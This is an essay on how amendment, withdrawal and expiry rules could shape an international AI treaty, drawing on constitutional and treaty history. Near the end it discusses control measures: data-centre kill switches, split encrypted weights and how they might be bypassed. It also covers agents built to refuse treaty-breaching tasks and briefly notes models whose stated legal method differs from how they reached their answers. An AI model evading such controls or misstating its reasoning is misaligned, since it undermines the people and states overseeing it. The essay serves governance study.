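Changing a definition can alter a treaty even more than changing a number. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define the work that a limit on AI progress should cover. They note that the simplest definition counts everything an AI company does and would be hard to evade. They prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety research, but would still rather include harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. That preference is sensible if the aim is to slow AI down. But if a treaty limited "capabilities activities" and let a secretariat choose the definition, the secretariat could extend the limit from a few training runs to whole companies without changing the number.

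A clearly stated purpose gives governments some protection, because they can compare each change with it. Governments could tell from the Montreal preamble that the limits might fall to zero. "Preventing superintelligence" is a weaker guide, since almost any restriction on computing might contribute to it. The treaty should also state what it is not meant to restrict, such as ordinary university research and the use of existing models.

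Drafters could cap the total change the Council can make to a limit in a year, so that it couldn't make three tenfold cuts in a month. A maximum cut of tenfold a year would allow for Ho and colleagues' central estimate but not their highest. The parties would decide on any larger cut.

Expiry dates let technical limits change quickly without making a mistake permanent. MIRI's draft makes a good start by limiting the Director-General's changes to 30 days, but nothing in Article III stops the Director-General from reissuing the same change on the 31st day. Once the Council approves a change, it has no expiry date. It would be safer if every change lapsed after a year unless the parties confirmed it, because its supporters, rather than its opponents, would then have to win the vote.

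In MIRI's draft, the parties control the Council mainly by electing ten of its members, five each year. The European Union gives its political bodies a more direct check. Under its AI Act, models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are presumed to pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can change that figure. The European Parliament or the Council of the EU can block a change by objecting within three months, or revoke the Commission's power to make changes.

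Courts can also enforce the line between technical and political choices. EU law reserves the "essential elements" of a subject for legislation. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules for border patrols at sea that the Council of the EU had adopted as an implementing measure. It did so because the powers of border guards over people on ships involved political choices and affected fundamental rights. A decision to make academics seek permission for their research might fail the same test, even if it were made by changing one number.

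International courts have less power, but they have corrected a misuse of a definition. The IMO's founding convention reserved at least eight seats on its safety committee for the "largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 the members left out Liberia and Panama, which were among the top eight by registered tonnage, because foreigners owned most of their ships. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960 that this breached the convention, and the members elected a new committee. Judges could similarly decide whether an AI secretariat had exceeded its powers without deciding whether 10²¹ FLOP was the right limit. The Court took almost 17 months to give its opinion, so an AI treaty would need a much faster tribunal and a rule on whether the disputed limit applied in the meantime.

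## Do strict amendment rules make agreements last?

Drafters often defend a strict amendment rule as a way to make an agreement last. Lasting can mean that the text stays the same, that the agreement stays in force, or that the parties keep complying with it. An agreement may last in one of these senses but not in the others.

Nobody amended the Articles of Confederation, and Americans replaced them after eight years. Norway's constitution of 1814 is still in force after more than 300 amendments, according to Ginsburg and Melton's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014). The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 with the same text, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale. When the five-year limit on American and Soviet offensive missiles expired in October 1977, both governments said they would keep to it while they negotiated a new one.

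Compliance matters most for an AI treaty, because a limit on training runs protects nobody if the parties secretly exceed it. But researchers have mostly studied how agreements' texts change and how long agreements stay in force, which are much easier to observe.

### What happened to constitutions

Constitutions offer the most data. In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, Lutz (1994) examined every amendment in the 50 American states since 1776, then checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. Constitutions with harder amendment procedures had fewer amendments a year, and longer constitutions had more. According to the law professor Rosalind Dixon in the National Constitution Center's *Amendment Reform Transcript*, Lutz ranked the US Constitution as the second hardest in the world to amend, after Yugoslavia's. Yugoslavia has since broken up, while the US Constitution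 is the oldest national constitution still in force, so the difficulty of amendment alone does not determine how long a constitution lasts.

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) traced the constitutions of independent states back to 1789 and found that only half lasted more than 19 years. They counted a constitution as ended when a government formally suspended or replaced it.

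*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, a 2007 draft of the study, measures flexibility by estimating how each part of the amendment procedure, such as the majority needed in the legislature, affected the chance of an amendment in a given year, with other conditions held constant. A simple count of amendments would not work, because the same political pressures can cause both amendments and the replacement of a constitution. The draft then uses survival analysis, the method Nyarko applied to American agreements, to test whether easily amended constitutions lasted longer.

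Constitutions that were easier to amend lasted much longer. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching the age of 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. If the risk of ending were the same every year, it would be about 0.7% a year for the flexible constitution and 4% for the rigid one.

Leaders who cannot change a rule lawfully may throw out the whole text. Brazil's constitution of 1934 barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election, so in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it. In the 1990s, presidents of Brazil and Argentina who wanted another term got their constitutions amended instead, and both constitutions survived because the presidents got the change they wanted. But an AI treaty that its most powerful party could always amend might last for decades without restraining that party.

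The draft also predicts that a rigid text can do well when technology and society change slowly, but badly when they change fast, which is worrying for AI. Letting courts reinterpret a constitution also made it last longer, which may help explain the American case. An AI treaty with a strict amendment rule would similarly depend on a tribunal or secretariat to adapt it.

This is still weak evidence that flexible amendment rules make constitutions last, because countries choose their own rules. Countries with calm politics may be more willing to adopt flexible rules, and their constitutions might have lasted without them.

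Two of the same researchers, Ginsburg and Melton, later found in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015) that a country's "amendment culture" was a better predictor of how often it amended its constitution than its formal amendment procedure was. They measured that culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. This is a problem for the earlier study, which measured flexibility on the assumption that procedures have a predictable effect on amendments.

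An ordinary majority in Parliament can change Britain's constitution, but politicians usually hold back, which shows that habits can matter a great deal. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, accept that culture matters but doubt that a single number can measure it, since some amendments are trivial and others transform a country.

The American case shows that this measure can be misleading. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that American amendment culture counts as "fossilized" on this measure, because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation. But twelve of the thirteen states had accepted a federal import duty at one time or another, and the unanimity rule blocked it. The score of zero therefore reflects the rule at least as much as any American reluctance to amend.

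Tsebelis (2025) argues in *Changing the Rules* that amendment rules matter, because amendments stay rare and minor only where the procedure is strict. Democracies that replace a constitution usually keep a similar amendment procedure, so a country's past amendment record may partly reflect its rules. Strict rules probably keep texts from changing, but there is no good evidence that they make agreements last.

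### What states write into treaties

In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She coded what each agreement provided for, including how long it would last and how a party could get out of it.

The typical agreement is not permanent. Koremenos found end dates in over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. Across the whole sample, 70% had a withdrawal clause and 19% had an escape clause, which lets a party suspend a duty in special circumstances without leaving. Some agreements had both.

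Koremenos's earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, explains end dates as a kind of insurance. Two states may both gain from a deal today without knowing which will gain more in ten years. A fixed term guarantees each a chance to renegotiate, though this takes time and money. States should therefore be more likely to choose fixed terms when they are very uncertain or dislike risk, and less likely when renegotiation takes more of both. The sample fits this pattern.

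These results describe what governments choose, and governments have probably learned something from writing thousands of treaties. But the results do not show that treaties with end dates or escape clauses work better. A state could include such a clause because it already expects to break its promise.

### Does any of this apply to rival AI powers?

Constitutions are an imperfect comparison for a US-China AI treaty. A country that discards its constitution normally writes another, whereas a failed AI treaty might leave nothing in its place. No court can force a superpower to obey a treaty the way citizens and courts can sometimes force a president to obey a constitution. The treaties in the sample are a closer comparison, but most deal with matters far less important than military power. Averages over hundreds of cases are also a poor guide to what two particular governments will do.

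The mechanism seems more useful than the percentages. A powerful actor that badly wants a change and cannot get it lawfully will look for another way. Vargas needed the army's support to get rid of a constitution, but a government may be able to leave a treaty just by giving written notice.

### How exit and amendment work together

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a party leave a treaty in whatever way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Where a treaty has no exit clause but the parties meant to allow withdrawal, Article 56 requires twelve months' notice. Under Article 55, a treaty does not end merely because the number of parties falls below the number needed for it to enter into force. If the Council of Europe's AI convention began with five parties and three of them left, it would still bind the other two, even if it no longer had much practical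 effect.

How a dissatisfied party behaves depends on both the amendment rule and the exit rule.

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to amend** | A dissatisfied party leaves | A dissatisfied party is tempted to cheat |
| **Easy to amend** | A majority can change the rules, but important parties can threaten to go | Outvoted parties must live with rules they opposed |

Any one party to the Council of Europe convention can block an amendment, which protects the text well but does little to keep parties from leaving. Withdrawal is easy under Article 35. A government that gave notice on 10 January would no longer be bound from 1 May.

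The international whaling agreement has a similar weakness. Changing its ban on commercial whaling takes a three-quarters majority, and in September 2018 Japan lost a vote on allowing some hunting again by 41 to 27. It left the following June and resumed commercial whaling the next day. The ban's text survived, but it no longer applied to one of the countries that most wanted to hunt whales. (Japan also stopped its hunts in the Antarctic and now whales only in its own waters, so the result was not all bad for whales.)

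The MIRI draft on If Anyone Builds It makes both amendment and exit difficult. The treaty has no end date, and a party may leave only if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has almost the same exit clause, which restrains states very little because each state decides for itself whether its interests are at risk.

The main obstacle to leaving is that, during the year of notice, a state must hand over or permanently disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. After it leaves, it can still face Protective Actions, including military strikes.

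These terms would work best against states that depend on others for chips. A superpower that left the treaty to build more advanced AI would have good reason to keep its data centres. Refusing to give them up would breach the treaty, and under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, leaving does not cancel responsibility for earlier breaches. But a government willing to risk military strikes would probably not worry much about legal responsibility.

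The United States has left many agreements recently. It withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. It left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, and that month President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the 1992 climate convention.

The Paris Agreement's withdrawal rules delayed the United States' first exit until after a presidential election. No party could give notice of withdrawal in its first three years as a member, and withdrawal took another year after that. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. His successor rejoined, and the country was outside for only 107 days. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year period had passed, so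 the exit took only a year. An AI treaty could use a similar waiting period to make exit depend on more than one election, though this would not help if the same government stayed in power.

### The threat to leave as a veto

A party may be able to block an amendment just by threatening to leave. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argued that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could go elsewhere. In a treaty, a threat to leave becomes an unofficial veto when the other parties believe the state would rather leave than accept the amendment, and when they prefer the old rules with that state to the new rules without it.

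Suppose two thirds of the parties to an AI treaty want to lower the compute threshold, and the United States threatens to leave if they do. The United States has about 75% of the computing power, on the estimate given earlier, so the treaty would cover at most a quarter without it. The other parties would probably drop the proposal, even though the amendment rule gives the United States no veto. The same threat from a small country with no large data centres would not affect the outcome.

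France obtained something close to an unofficial veto in the European Economic Community without any amendment to the voting rules. In 1965 it stopped attending meetings of the Council, partly because majority voting was about to extend to more subjects. It returned after the Luxembourg compromise of January 1966, and for years afterwards governments generally avoided outvoting a member that said a very important interest was at stake.

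A threat to withdraw can also win concessions outside a treaty's procedures. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the NPT, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and help in obtaining two reactors if it froze its nuclear programme. The deal collapsed, and North Korea again announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

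Drafters cannot stop parties from threatening to leave, but they can make such threats less believable by ensuring that every party, including the strongest, would lose something important by leaving. A party that left might lose access to shared safety research or to chips made with other members' equipment. Even if an agreement gives the United States and China no formal veto over training limits, which may look fairer, the other parties may still have to negotiate as if each had one.

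### Permanent, fixed-term and interim agreements

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 some governments, including Indonesia's, preferred renewable 25-year periods, because the nuclear powers would then have to show progress on disarmament to get each renewal. The conference instead made the treaty permanent without a vote, as part of a package that included promises on disarmament and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

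The indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 removed the danger that the treaty would lapse, which is a large benefit, but it also removed the best chance to bargain that countries without nuclear weapons had. They still do not have the zone free of nuclear weapons that they sought in the Middle East, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

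New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. The two governments used the full extension in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the numerical limits, and in September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year. The two governments made no binding agreement to do so before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

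A deadline gave the parties a reason to negotiate, but it could not make them agree. A fixed duration is useful when the parties would want to renew on roughly the same terms, but dangerous when relations may be at their worst on the expiry date. Even a short lapse in an AI agreement could be long enough for a large training run.

An interim agreement can avoid the gap by continuing until the parties replace it. Intelsat's first agreement, in 1964, called for a report on permanent terms by January 1969, with the goal of bringing them into force a year later. A conference to negotiate them opened in Washington in February 1969, but the governments did not agree on a text until May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The satellites kept working under the interim rules until then.

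The delay let the United States keep its majority for longer, but the country eventually accepted the 40% cap because it needed its partners. A satellite link requires a ground station at both ends, so an American company could not connect a telephone call to Paris without French cooperation. European governments were also planning their own satellites.

### Would Forethought's interim plan survive AGI?

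Under Forethought's Intelsat-style draft treaty, the deadline for permanent terms would depend on when AGI arrived. If an expert committee decided that AGI had arrived in 2028, the deadline would be 2033. If it arrived in 2043, members would have only two years, because the draft sets 2045 as the latest possible deadline.

The draft has no provision for failed talks. If the interim terms continued, the United States would keep 52% of the votes and have little reason to compromise. If they lapsed, members would no longer have a treaty duty to seek approval before training models above 10²⁷ FLOP, and the race the project was meant to prevent could begin.

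The draft does not make clear how many votes the permanent terms would need. Amendments need a two-thirds majority, but the draft does not list these "definitive arrangements" among the major decisions, and other decisions need only a simple majority. The United States could argue that its 52% of the vote was enough to settle the permanent terms alone. The list of major decisions may not be meant to be complete, but the draft should state which majority applies.

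A better fallback would be terms that take effect automatically if the talks fail and give the strongest member a reason to negotiate. For example, the American share of the votes could drop to 40% at the deadline, as it did in Intelsat, unless six of the nine founders agreed on something else. The ban on unapproved training runs would continue in the meantime.

Even a well-written fallback might not matter if one country had gained a decisive advantage by then. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that states lagging behind may expect a leader to abandon its promises once its lead in capability is large enough. If MacAskill is right that an intelligence explosion might take several months to a few years, it could be over before the five-year deadline.

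Forethought tries to deal with this through hardware as well as votes. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt its model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and divide them among the founders. Decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders.

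These measures could give the other members something like the ground stations that Intelsat's partners controlled. But a government that seized the data centre where the model runs might find a way to copy the weights or disable the switch. Even a working switch would be hard to use against a country whose hospitals and armed forces depended on the AI. The partners' bargaining power would be greatest before AGI, so I think they should settle the most important permanent terms then, especially limits on any one country's control. They could leave the division of profits until later.

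### Should one generation bind the next?

A permanent agreement also raises the question of what its drafters owe to people who had no part in writing it. Thomas Jefferson argued against permanence in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He wrote that the earth "belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use it but may not restrict how later generations use it. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and eight months. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, which is about how long the typical constitution lasts.

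Jefferson argued that giving later generations the power to repeal a law is not equivalent to having the law expire, because factions and private interests can block repeal. The same reasoning supports expiry dates for an AI treaty's technical limits.

Madison replied in February 1790 that if a government expired regularly, it would lose the respect that comes with age, and there might be a dangerous interval before the next one. He argued that the living may fairly inherit some of the debts of the dead because they also inherit benefits, such as the independence won in the Revolution. He also thought people could consent tacitly to existing laws by not repealing them. Otherwise, even majority rule would need everyone's fresh agreement each time a new member joined society.

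In the first draft of their study (2006), Elkins and colleagues broadly side with Madison. They accept that enduring constitutions limit what later generations can choose, but argue that institutions need time to become established and that citizens can defend only the limits they know well. The point about institutions could also apply to an AI inspectorate, whose staff would need years to learn how to detect hidden training runs.

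Both arguments apply to parts of an AI treaty. Jefferson's is strongest for technical limits and the founders' privileges, which can become wrong or unfair over time and which the parties can safely let lapse. Madison's is stronger for inspections and a ban on the most dangerous training runs, where any gap in the rules could be dangerous. A catastrophe would also bind later generations far more completely than a treaty could, because they could not repeal it.

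### Can some clauses be beyond amendment?

Drafters sometimes try to make a principle impossible to amend, however large the majority. Norway's constitution of 1814 prohibited amendments that contradicted its principles or altered its "spirit". Germany's constitution of 1949 protects human dignity and democracy from amendment because the Nazis had used legal means to destroy the previous republic. By contrast, *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that every rule in the US Constitution can be amended, and that this both contributes to the Constitution's democratic legitimacy and endangers liberal democracy.

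An AI agreement could use such a clause to prevent its members from ever giving one country sole control of the most capable systems. An ordinary supermajority rule might not be enough, since a country with very capable AI could pressure or manipulate the other members.

But drafters can protect bad principles as easily as good ones. In 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently stopped the federal government from abolishing slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the country abolished slavery four years later. Fiji's 2013 constitution protects from amendment the immunity it grants to people involved in the country's coups. An unamendable clause also doesn't stop someone from discarding the whole text. Tunisia's 2014 constitution had several unamendable provisions, and President Kais Saied replaced it in 2022.

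In a treaty, an unamendable clause is weaker still, because the parties can all agree to end the treaty and sign another without the clause. It could still stop a majority from changing the rule it protects. Someone would also have to judge whether an amendment violated the clause, as Germany's constitutional court does.

The MIRI draft's preamble calls for preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", which suggests that conditions might change. But the treaty has no end date, and any party could veto an amendment to its purpose. If researchers found a convincing way to make superintelligence safe, one government could keep the ban in place for every party that remained in the treaty. It would be better to specify in advance what evidence would reopen the question and who would assess it.

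### AI agents that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests making governments' promises harder to break by having states deploy AI agents that follow instructions except where doing so would violate a chosen treaty. Human officials could still break the treaty themselves, but the constraint could matter a great deal if agents came to do much of a government's work.

In the simplest version, an agent would check a task before starting it. It would look for treaty provisions the task might breach, work out what they mean, and consult any tribunal's rulings if the text was unclear. It would then estimate the risk of a breach. If that risk was above a level the parties had set, the agent would refuse and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative.

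There is some evidence that AI can do the legal reasoning. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a leading international law contest, and judges gave them average to superior marks. It is harder to know whether an agent will follow the treaty when it is not monitored. In another experiment, models correctly described the method for identifying customary law but had not used it to reach their answers.

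Partial amendments may also be harder for agents to handle than the paper suggests. According to the paper, these amendments may leave different states with different duties, but this is not a problem for the agents as long as each knows which version applies to its state. Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, however, a state that has accepted an amendment still owes the old duties to a state that has not, so its agents would need both versions, an up-to-date list of who had accepted what, and a way to handle tasks that affected both groups.

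They would also need to know when an amendment took effect. Under the MIRI draft, for instance, lawyers could disagree about whether 90 days of silence was enough to change the treaty. One government's agents might apply the new text while another's applied the old one, and each government could accuse the other of a breach.

Someone must therefore control the official text that the agents use. If each government could update its own agents, it could load a false amendment or remove the treaty, so the agents would make its promise to comply little more credible. If only the treaty's secretariat could update them, outsiders would have partial control over a state's military and civil service, which few governments would accept.

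As a compromise, agents could accept a new text only if both their own government and the depositary had digitally signed it. Either could then block a false change. But if a government refused to sign a valid amendment, its agents would keep following the old treaty, so every government would have a veto that it might not have under the amendment rule.

Withdrawal would need its own procedure. A withdrawing state's agents should follow the treaty during the notice period and stop when it ends, even if the other parties want them to continue. Otherwise a state could lawfully leave the treaty and still be unable to use its own agents for anything the treaty had prohibited. Parties might deliberately have agents keep enforcing a few promises after withdrawal, such as sharing the benefits of AI with countries that gave up their own programmes. They would need to be very sure of the wording,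 because the agents might go on enforcing it after every government that signed it had changed its mind.
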